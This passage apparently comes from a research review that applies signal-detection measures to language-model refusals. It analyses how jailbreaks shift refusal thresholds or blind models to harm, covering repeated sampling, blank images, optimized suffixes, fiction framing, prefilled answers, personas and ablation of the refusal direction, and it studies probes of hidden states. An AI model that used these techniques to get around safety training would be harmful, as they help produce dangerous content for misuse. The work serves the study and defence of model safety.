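These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. A similar assumption failed when Cacioli tested it on language models answering factual questions. Cacioli plotted z(H) against z(F) at many confidence levels, which should give a line with a slope of 1 if the variances are equal. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between about 0.5 and 0.85, so the evidence varied more for correct answers (the signal in that study) than for wrong ones.

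If refusals behave the same way, the error in d' can be large. Keep the harmless mean at 0 and the harmful mean at 2.5, but let the harmful standard deviation be 1.67, for a slope of 0.6. At a threshold of 1, the model refuses 81.6% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones, and the calculated d' is 1.9. At a threshold of 3, it refuses 38.2% and 0.13%, and the calculated d' is 2.7. A measure that allows for the slope s is

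dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

which equals 1.82 at both thresholds.

A single pair of rates can't determine s, because it gives only one operating point, and any number of ROC curves pass through that point. Gupta and Tanwisuth, for instance, draw their models' curves from the equal-variance formula and an average d', and describe them as summaries of the models' behavior. Tracing a real curve takes several thresholds. One way to get them is to run the plain and wrapped requests under a lenient, a neutral and a strict system prompt. If the wrapped points fall on the curve for the plain requests, the attack has shifted the model's threshold, and if they fall below it, the model has lost sensitivity. This test is rough because system prompts can also change sensitivity a little. Varying the temperature is a worse choice, since Cacioli found that it changed AUROC as well as the criterion.

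### Why success over many tries is not a shift

Some studies count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts gets an answer. The success rate measured this way can be high even when the threshold hasn't moved. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it answers at least once is about 63%. Its refusal rate per attempt is still 99%, and d' and c haven't changed.

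Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate was based on the best of 392 responses per request, as picked by a scoring model, while the lower rate was based on a single response per request.

They also tested repetition alone as an attack. They sent the 160 prompts from the earlier comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature of 2.0. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the prompts. In the earlier comparison, with about as many tries, the best jailbreak scored 88% on Llama 2 and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, and some of the prompts weren't harmful in the first place, but the result suggests that most of the jailbreaks added little to the effect of repeated tries.

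In another experiment, with 100 harmful prompts, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the success rate over 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures gave more prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none, but they also made many prompts less likely to succeed on any one try, which kept the average steady. An attacker can exploit this decision noise by sampling repeatedly.

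To look for a shift, a researcher should compare refusal rates per attempt, with and without the attack. Some attacks search through many wrappers and keep whichever one worked, so some of their successes will be due to luck. For these attacks, the researcher should run the chosen wrapper again on both the harmful request and its harmless partner, and calculate the refusal rates from the new attempts.

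### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, with instructions such as to answer directly, refuse, ask for clarification or rely on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt named a priority, an explicit one stated when to apply it, and the clearest also gave instructions for uncertain cases. They tested ten open-weight models under these prompts on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Because of the cost, they tested three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests.

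The study's effect sizes are partial η² values, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. Prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d', while clarity had 0.188 for c and 0.014 for d'.

The gap between 0.286 and 0.080 somewhat overstates the difference, because the raw changes were of similar size. The average c was 0.25 higher under prompts to answer than under prompts to refuse, and the average d' was 0.21 higher under prompts to answer than under prompts to rely on evidence. Since d' has about twice the sampling error of c, the same change accounts for less of its variation. The consistency of the shifts in c is more persuasive, since they went the same way in all 13 models, while the differences in d' varied in direction. The results for clarity are cleaner still, as c fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36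 with the clearest, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

The commercial models add little to this. A check that gave all 13 models the same requests used 20 harmless and 8 harmful ones, so each harmful request accounted for 12.5 percentage points of H. Varying the wording of the system prompt produced more answers but didn't add requests. The main finding doesn't depend on the commercial models, since partial η² for prompt family was 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d' among the ten open-weight models alone. The ranking of models by d', which Gemini 3.1 Pro leads at 4.08, is less certain because the models at the top and bottom faced different requests.

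Counting only explicit refusals as "yes" is a larger concern. Across all responses, including those to a third benchmark that the d' analysis left out, about a third were requests for clarification, and the share rose to 47% under prompts that asked for such requests. If a model stops refusing a harmful request and instead asks about the user's purpose, H falls and c may rise, but the model has given no harmful help. Some of the apparent reluctance to refuse may therefore be a preference for asking questions.

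The same goes for "safe help", in which a model declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a harmless alternative. The judge, a small Llama model that saw only the response, agreed with a human rater on only 5 of the 27 responses that the rater labeled as safe help. It labeled 15 of the others as compliance, which doesn't affect d' or c because safe help and compliance both count as "no", but the six it labeled as refusals do affect these measures.

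### Blank images

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, researchers added a plain white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests that never mention an image, and sent them to 17 open models. Five of the models had a reasoning mode that could be on or off, which made 22 settings in total. Both sets of requests came from OR-Bench. The harmless ones were hard enough that, without the image, models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them depending on the setting, which left room for the refusal rate to change.

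The image clearly moved c in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Sensitivity was unchanged in 11 settings, lower in 8 and higher in 3.

Two of the looser models show how different these changes can be. The table lists the values calculated from their refusal rates using the formulas and the log-linear correction. The last column is the threshold measured from the harmless mean.

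| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c | −z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Pixtral-12B, text only | 48.2% | 3.6% | −0.04 | −1.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| Pixtral-12B, blank image | 23.8% | 4.2% | −0.71 | −1.72 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.72 |

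Both models refused about half as many harmful requests with the image as without it. In LLaVA, refusals of harmless requests also fell, d' stayed the same, and c and −z(F) each rose by 0.85. Either a raised refusal threshold or a shift that made every request seem less harmful by the same amount would produce these results.

In Pixtral, refusals of harmless requests hardly changed and d' fell by 0.75. This fits blindness, or a weakened link between recognizing harm and deciding to refuse. The study still counts Pixtral among the seven settings whose threshold became looser, because it measures the threshold by c, which rose by 0.29. c rose because it is measured from the midpoint between the harmless and harmful means, and that midpoint fell when the evidence from harmful requests weakened. Pixtral's threshold fell slightly when measured from the harmless mean.

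Pixtral is the only such case. In the other 16 settings with a clear shift, −z(F), which can be calculated for every setting from the study's values of c and d', moved in the same direction as c. A separate check that doesn't assume bell curves supports this result. For harmless and harmful requests separately, the researchers counted how many the image changed from answered to refused and how many it changed from refused to answered. The net change was clear for both types of request in 14 settings, and in all 14 both types moved in the same direction.

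Unequal variances may explain some of the changes in d'. With reasoning on, GLM-4.6V-Flash refused 77.1% of harmful and 12.9% of harmless requests without the image, and 60.7% and 2.4% with it. Its d' rose by 0.35, but it would be odd if a white rectangle helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The two points also fit a single ROC curve with a slope of about 0.56, within the range that Cacioli found for factual questions, so perhaps only the threshold moved. This is only a possibility, because a line can be fitted to any two points. The same explanation won't work for Pixtral, because a slope below 1 would make d' rise as the threshold rose.

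A second judge agreed with the first judge's labels on 95.3% of 85,927 answers, and the 16 shifts that were clear under both judges had the same direction under each. The researchers didn't grade the answers for harmful content, so the fall in refusals is an upper limit on what an attacker would gain. The study then examines and edits hidden states to find out where in the model the image acts.

### Asking models to predict their refusals

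A model's prediction of its own behavior is a second kind of evidence that needs no access to hidden states. Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two paraphrases of each. The model then received the request itself in a fresh conversation. Here the signal is an actual refusal and the "yes" response is a prediction of refusal, so d' measures how well a model predicts its own refusals rather than how well it recognizes harm.

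The models predicted refusals well, with d' ranging from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 405B had a d' of 3.29, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its predictions were right only 80.0% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Llama predicted many refusals that did not happen, which gave it a c of −0.86.

Some of that bias could be a preference for the word "yes". In their tests of when models act, Dong and colleagues checked for this kind of preference by also reversing the question, so that "no" meant acting. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no". Asking models both whether they would refuse and whether they would comply would check predictions of refusal in the same way.

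Predictions were much worse for requests that a model refused only some of the time, with d' falling by 40% to 75%. Decision noise would have this effect even in a model with perfect knowledge of its own tendencies, because whether it refused on any given attempt would still be partly random.

Gondil used no jailbreaks, but a researcher could apply the method to them by showing a model a wrapped request, asking whether it would refuse, and then sending the request in a new conversation. If the model predicted a refusal and then answered, that would be strong evidence that the wrapper had not completely hidden the harm. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern on requests without wrappers. It wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted compliance 3 times, and its error rate was highest on requests that Gondil had graded "likely harmful". Gondil suggests that models recognize the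 harm in these requests but refuse less readily than they predict.

A failed prediction would be weaker evidence of blindness, because the model might recognize harm and still misjudge whether it would refuse. Asking about refusal also draws the model's attention to the possibility that something is wrong with the request, which may affect the result.

### Standard jailbreaks on harmless requests

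System prompts and blank images are unusual jailbreaks. The developer normally controls the system prompt, and a blank image contains no persona, argument or cipher. The results show that a change in context can greatly change how often a model refuses with little loss of d', but a role-play attack or an optimized suffix might work differently. To find out, researchers need to apply standard attacks to harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

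*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does part of this. It evaluates a method for training models to ignore jailbreaks, using harmful requests written as attacks and harmless requests written in a similar style. The harmless requests show whether a model has merely learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak. But the two groups come from different datasets and don't share wrappers, so a difference between H and F could reflect the wrappers as well as the requests.

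*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) has a design closer to what the calculation requires. It puts the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair in the same wrapper, using 257 jailbreak templates and four encodings, with ten wrappers per pair in the test set. The study uses these prompts to evaluate probes of hidden states. Sending them to chat models and labeling the answers would give H and F for each standard attack, with the unwrapped pairs as the baseline.

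## Reading harm recognition and refusal from hidden states

Researchers read the hidden states to test the explanations that they can't tell apart by counting refusals. They need a model with downloadable weights and a way to turn a vector of thousands of numbers into a single score.

### From a vector to a score

The simplest way is to take a difference of means. A researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the hidden state h at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

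r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Dividing r by its own length gives a direction of length one, r̂. The score of any new request is its projection onto that direction:

s = h · r̂ = h₁r̂₁ + h₂r̂₂ + …

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average scores are then 5.8 for harmful requests and 0.8 for harmless ones. A new request with hidden state (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly nearer the harmful average. Dividing the gap between the average scores by the standard deviation of scores within each group gives a d' for the reading.

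A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, but a training procedure such as logistic regression chooses the weights to separate labeled examples. It can therefore use numbers that a difference of means ignores. Suppose the first number in the hidden state averages 2 higher for harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 1. The second number has the same average for both kinds of request and also has a standard deviation of 1, but its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the first. The difference of means gives the second number no weight, so its d' is 2. A probe can subtract 0.8 times the second number from the first, which cancels enough noise to lower the standard deviation to 0.6 and raise d' to 3.3. Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the difference of means is the best linear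 direction when the noise is equally large in every direction and the same for both groups.

The extra freedom also makes overfitting easier. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on at most 450 requests, with hidden states of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. When each hidden state has more numbers than there are requests, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe therefore has to be judged on new requests, so Tsatsos tested each one on a type of request left out of its training data.

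### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a difference of means to control refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged hidden states separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. The difference between the two averages gave one candidate direction per layer and token. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

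To remove the direction, they subtracted each hidden state's projection onto it, at every layer and token:

h' = h − (h · r̂) r̂

In the two-number example, removing the direction changes (2, 3) to (−0.16, 0.12), which scores zero. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier rated many of their answers unsafe. When the researchers instead added the direction at a single layer (h' = h + r), the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, and its response described yoga as potentially dangerous.

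That answer has two possible explanations. The edit may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified. Arditi and colleagues' method doesn't show which is right, because they found the direction by contrasting harmful instructions, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which the models mostly answered. A score along such a direction could reflect harmfulness, the coming refusal, or both. The distinction hardly matters for ordinary requests, but it matters for successful jailbreaks, where the request is harmful and the model doesn't refuse.

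### Two places in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the fixed tokens that normally follow a request. Because these tokens contain no information about the request, their effect suggested that the model forms its refusal at those tokens, after it has read the whole request. The researchers therefore compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the hidden state at the last token of the whole input.

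They sorted plain requests, without any jailbreaks, into four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. The groups in which the model behaved as intended served as reference clusters. For each request in the other two groups, the researchers checked at every layer which cluster's center its hidden state was closer to. The outcome depends on what organizes the hidden states:

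| Group tested | Nearer cluster if states group by harmfulness | Nearer cluster if states group by refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Both groups followed the harmfulness column at the last token of the request and the refusal column at the last token of the input. Zhao and colleagues also checked all the fixed tokens after the request and a few tokens before them. Only the last token of the request gave the harmfulness pattern in every model they tested.

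These results are the basis for reading the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues found little overlap between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84°. *HARC* also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the clustering test leaves another explanation open. The states at the last token of the input might also represent harmfulness, but as the model judges it, which can be wrong. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless, the request would cluster with the harmless ones and the model would answer it, producing the same pattern as grouping by refusal.

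### The reply-inversion test

To close the gap, the researchers used steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. They computed the harm direction at the last token of the request by subtracting the center of the harmless cluster from the center of the harmful one. Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two directions by refusals alone.

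Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that recognizes harm should answer with an affirmative word instead of the refusal it would normally give. The prompt described what the user wanted, then asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". If the refusal direction had represented harmfulness, adding it should also have produced "Certainly".

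A change in the model's representation of the request's harmfulness explains both effects of the harm direction. If the direction only promoted agreeable words, it should have made models more willing to answer ordinary requests, but it made them refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with a harmful request that the model had called harmful by answering "Certainly". Subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changed the stated judgment to "No". If the refusal direction made requests look more harmful, adding it would have reinforced "Certainly", so the result fits better with a direction that promotes words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

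On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Zhao and colleagues' post objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers agreed that the effect may be shallow, and said that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does to the output. They also said that without the instruction to choose between two words, steering sometimes produced a refusal to answer and sometimes something like "No". The experiment is therefore better evidence that the refusal direction does not measure harmfulness than that it represents a decision to decline.

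### Token and layer

The choice of token affects which direction a researcher finds, as well as whether a reading reflects harmfulness or refusal. Llorente-Saguer computed directions in four small chat models from the same prompts at the same layer, once from the last token of the input and once from the largest value that each number in the hidden state reached anywhere in the prompt. The two directions were about 73° apart on average, while unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90° apart. Yet each direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.90 when applied to the other kind of reading. Very different directions can therefore achieve a high AUROC, so a high AUROC doesn't establish that a researcher has found a unique harm direction.

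A harm score read from the last token of a request can reflect the token itself, because a token's hidden state also carries information about which token it is. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same kind of safety training to models from 75 separate pretraining runs and computed a harm direction in each, using the same token position as Zhao and colleagues. In 71 of the 75, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in scores across prompts, so the scores mostly reflected how the prompt ended rather than whether it was harmful. This is likely because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

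In the data Llorente-Saguer used, every harmful instruction from AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks, had final punctuation. Checking for punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99 without any language model, so Llorente-Saguer removed it from all the prompts before reading the hidden states.

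If the requests can't be edited, a researcher can subtract from each request's score the average for all requests that end in the same token. After Chang and colleagues did this, the readings from different pretraining runs on the same data still had a correlation of 0.74 in most of the datasets they studied. Something other than the final token was therefore consistently affecting the scores, though not necessarily harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues' clustering result would be open to the same doubt if their harmful and harmless requests tended to end in different tokens. Their inversion test reduces this doubt somewhat, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that tracked punctuation would turn "No" into "Certainly".

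The results also depend on which layer is read. In Llorente-Saguer's tests of Qwen2.5 models, the difference of means dropped below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 of 24, although other layers did much better. A researcher who read one of the weaker layers could wrongly conclude that the model was blind to harm. Trying every layer on the test requests and reporting the best one overstates performance, because some layers will do well by luck. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training requests, but the choice was unstable, ranging from layer 12 to layer 23 for Llama 3.1 8B depending on which requests were held out. A researcher comparing plain and jailbroken requests should choose the layer using plain requests and then use that layer for both.

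### Words that give the label away

Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in vocabulary, even when their endings are identical. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with a classifier that uses only word counts. It separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe that scored 0.99 on the same comparison would not have been shown to detect anything beyond vocabulary. For their own tests, the researchers took both kinds of request from one dataset, which lowered the classifier's AUROC to between 0.834 and 0.846.

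Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that a probe can fail badly when its training data contain such shortcuts. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training, but most of the simple word-count classifiers the team tried also exceeded 95%. The probes did far worse on other datasets. One probe for Gemma 3 4B, trained on Alpaca's instructions and a set of forbidden questions, flagged only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

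The probe no longer separated harmful from harmless requests, so an unsuitable threshold alone cannot explain its low detection rate. It flagged 9.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, so its d' between the harmful requests and Dolly was −0.12, no better than guessing. The same calculation gives a d' of at most about 0.9 for the other probes. Perhaps the separation disappeared because probes trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions had learned partly to tell questions from instructions.

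Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar, for example by naming bread as the thing to make. The probes still labeled 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful requests more than their content.

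XSTest gives hidden states a fairer test because its 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests use the same alarming words, pairing killing a Python process with killing a person. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so the hidden states contained information about harm that the words alone did not reveal. On a second set of prompts, drawn mostly from OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests in that set that merely sound harmful, so at least part of what they detected was the appearance of harm.

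The matched pairs needed for refusal counts therefore also work for probes, provided that the requests also end in the same token. Researchers should report a text-only classifier's result on the same pairs, because the probe's margin over that classifier is more informative than the probe's AUROC.

### Frozen probes and moving thresholds

A researcher can apply a probe trained on plain requests to altered ones without changing it. This tests whether the probe's direction still separates the altered requests and whether their scores have stayed in the same place. Refitting the threshold while keeping the weights tests only the direction. A new probe trained on the altered requests can find any direction that separates them, even one along which the plain requests never differed.

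For a jailbreak that changes only the prompt, it makes sense to start with the frozen probe. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the later layers process hidden states by the same rules as before and can't adapt to the attack as a new probe can.

Lee and colleagues did the most thorough test of a frozen probe, although their attack changed the weights instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which cut the models' refusal rates on harmful test requests from more than 90% to at most 6%. They trained a probe at each of four depths in each original model, using 200 harmful and 200 benign requests, and applied it unchanged to the same requests in the fine-tuned models. With three training runs per model, there were 72 tests.

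| Test | AUROC | Accuracy at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe after fine-tuning | 0.750–0.995 | 50%–95% |
| Word counts only | 0.834–0.846 | |
| New probe, three models never trained to refuse | 0.907–0.944 | |
| New probe, chat versions of those three models | 0.946–0.976 | |

The frozen probe still mostly ranked harmful requests above benign ones, and its AUROC was higher than that of the word counts in 67 of the 72 tests. But in 49 of the tests, its accuracy at the original threshold was 60% or lower, where guessing would give 50%.

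The two results are compatible because shifting all the scores equally doesn't change their ranking. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold at 1.25. The probe is right 89% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.96. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the AUROC is still 0.96, but the probe now flags only 4% of harmful requests and its accuracy falls to 52%. In Lee and colleagues' data, accuracy was lowest where the average score had moved furthest, and some of the frozen probes labeled almost every request harmless.

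Both accuracy and AUROC are needed here, because accuracy alone would suggest that fine-tuning had blinded these models, and AUROC alone would hide the shift in scores. A shift in the harm signal common to all requests would produce this pattern, but so would a change unrelated to harm that happened to move the hidden states along the probe's direction. A wrapper can also move the hidden states in this way, because it adds text to every request, so readings of hidden states need the neutral-text control as much as refusal counts do.

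Refitting the threshold improved accuracy in many of the tests and reduced it in some. Lee and colleagues set the new threshold so that 5% of a separate group of benign requests would exceed it, which requires no harmful examples.

The table's comparison with word counts favors the frozen probe, because the probe was trained on the original model's representations of the same requests it was tested on, whereas the word-count classifier was tested on requests it hadn't seen. Lee and colleagues ran a stricter version on Llama 3.1 8B, with different requests for training and testing. The frozen probe's AUROC then ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, at worst barely above the 0.813 for word counts. Refitting the threshold raised the probe's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of request, from 60% to 71%.

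AUROC can also stay high when detection drops sharply at the strict thresholds a practical filter would need. Llorente-Saguer reports that safety training rotated the harm direction in Gemma 3 by 73°. Using the old direction on the chat model lowered AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.922, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests caught fell from 75% to 18%. Smaller rotations did less damage in the four model families Tsatsos studied, where later training rotated the direction by 17° to 35° and changed AUROC on XSTest by less than 0.03. If the noise is equal in all directions, a reading along the old direction keeps a share of d' equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, which is 87% for 30° and 29% for 73°.

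### Information the model may not use

After fine-tuning had almost abolished refusal in Lee and colleagues' models, a probe could still distinguish harmful from benign requests. Lee and colleagues also tested three base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to refuse. They gave these models exactly the same input tokens as their chat versions and trained a new probe on each. The AUROC was only 0.026 to 0.043 lower in the base models. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to distinguish all sorts of texts, so its survival after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the models knew they should refuse or that their safety mechanism was intact.

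Models that have lost the ability to refuse provide similar evidence. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" versions of chat models, with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction edited out of the weights. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests were as easy to detect in these versions as in the originals, with AUROCs that differed by no more than 0.003, although only the originals refused them.

A successful probe also does not show which information the model uses when it refuses. When Llorente-Saguer removed the direction found at the last token of the input, AUROC at that position fell by 0.19 to 0.40, but readings based on the largest values across the prompt changed by at most 0.02. Several signals of harmfulness can coexist in a hidden state, and a probe may detect one that the rest of the model does not use.

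If a frozen probe still separates harmful from harmless requests inside a jailbreak, and does so better than a text-only classifier, the attack has not erased that information at the probed layer and token. This is evidence against complete blindness, but it doesn't show that the model still treats the request as harmful, or that the remaining signal would have led to a refusal if the attack hadn't interfered.

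A low score is harder to interpret. The attack may have hidden the harm, or moved the information to another direction, layer or token. The probe may also never have learned the relevant kind of harm, since Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. If a new probe trained on wrapped pairs succeeds where the frozen one failed, the model still represents the difference, though perhaps in a form that its later layers never learned to use.

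## How different attacks change the two internal signals

Some kinds of jailbreak weaken the refusal signal in the hidden states and leave the harm signal largely intact, while others weaken the harm signal or both signals. Results also differ between studies of the same kind of attack, sometimes because the studies measure the signals at different tokens.

The position of added text matters because a chat model's hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding text after a harmful request doesn't change the hidden states inside the request, so even a successful attack of this kind can't lower a harm signal read at the request's last word, only at later tokens. Rewording the request, or putting a persona or story before it, can change the reading at the request itself.

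### Optimized suffixes

Arditi and colleagues studied one optimized suffix that made Qwen 1.8B Chat answer harmful requests. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions that it normally refuses, each presented alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length to control for the effect of added text. They measured how closely the hidden state at the last token before the answer aligned with the refusal direction, and took the same measurement on 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

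The refusal signal was very high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high when a random string followed them. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about its level for the harmless instructions.

To find out why, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each gather information from earlier tokens. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but adding the optimized suffix shifted their attention to it, and they contributed much less to the refusal signal. The evidence of harm may still have been present at the instruction's tokens but not reached the end of the prompt, which would be a weakened link (case D in the worked example).

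*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a similar effect for suffixes from gradient-based searches in general. It measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the hidden states at the final chat tokens. These suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as similarly structured text. In some layers, they supplied nearly all the attention output, leaving almost nothing from the harmful instruction.

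Arditi and colleagues caution that they analyzed only one model and one suffix. Because their direction may also reflect harmfulness, the drop could mean that the suffix hid the harm from the model. They contrast their result with that of Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if suffixes suppress refusal and leave the harm signal intact, but the difference could also come from the models, the suffixes or the tokens. Measuring both signals on the same prompts would help settle this. *HARC* does so for other attacks but leaves out optimized suffixes, citing the earlier analysis by Arditi and colleagues.

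*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and reports less clear-cut results. In each model, the researchers identified the attention head that contributes most to words of refusal and the one that contributes most to words of agreement. They scaled the outputs so that the refusal head averages 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head averages 1 on safe ones. With an optimized suffix, the refusal head's output in Llama 2 7B stayed at 0.9997, while the agreement head's rose from −0.02 to 0.98. In the other four models, the refusal head's output was between 0.73 and 0.99, and the agreement head's rose each time.

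These numbers don't fit the study's summary that every attack suppresses the refusal head. In Llama 2 7B, the suffix seems to have added a push toward agreement that outweighed an intact refusal signal, which is closer to a raised threshold than to blindness. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arditi and colleagues, who used a different model and read the whole hidden state, which many heads contribute to.

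### Framing phrases and pre-written openings

Some suffixes are ordinary phrases that describe the request as fictional or satirical. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after finding that optimized suffixes didn't work on either model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers searched for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm. They treated the features shared by all seven categories as refusal features, and the rest, which seemed to encode particular subjects such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

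The framing phrases lowered the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a word marking the request as fiction caused a large part of the drop. With that word present, turning down the harm features had much less effect on the refusal features than it did without the word. Perhaps the word interferes with the route by which the harm features normally trigger refusal.

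An attacker who controls more of the model's input can also write the first words of its answer. Researchers usually measure both signals at positions before those words, so the attack can't change either signal there. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor that reads Qwen2.5 1.5B's representation of harm flagged every harmful prompt under this attack and no harmless ones. The model still recognized harm, so the attack must have acted on what the model did next.

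### Personas and role-play

*HARC* has the fullest comparison of attacks because it measures both signals on the same prompts. It covers a persona attack, a semantic rewriting attack and a code attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It computes the harm and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts without any attack, then measures where successful attack prompts fall along those directions.

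The main reading for Llama comes from layer 27 of 32, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, the two directions are closely aligned, so a reading there could hardly show one signal falling without the other. Researchers who read a middle layer might therefore conclude that an attack hides harm from the model when it only suppresses refusal.

At layer 27, the persona attack left Llama's harm signal high and suppressed its refusal signal. The harm signal was active from layer 12 to layer 28, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer. In Qwen, both signals were moderate to high on the persona prompts, which suggests a weaker effect on refusal.

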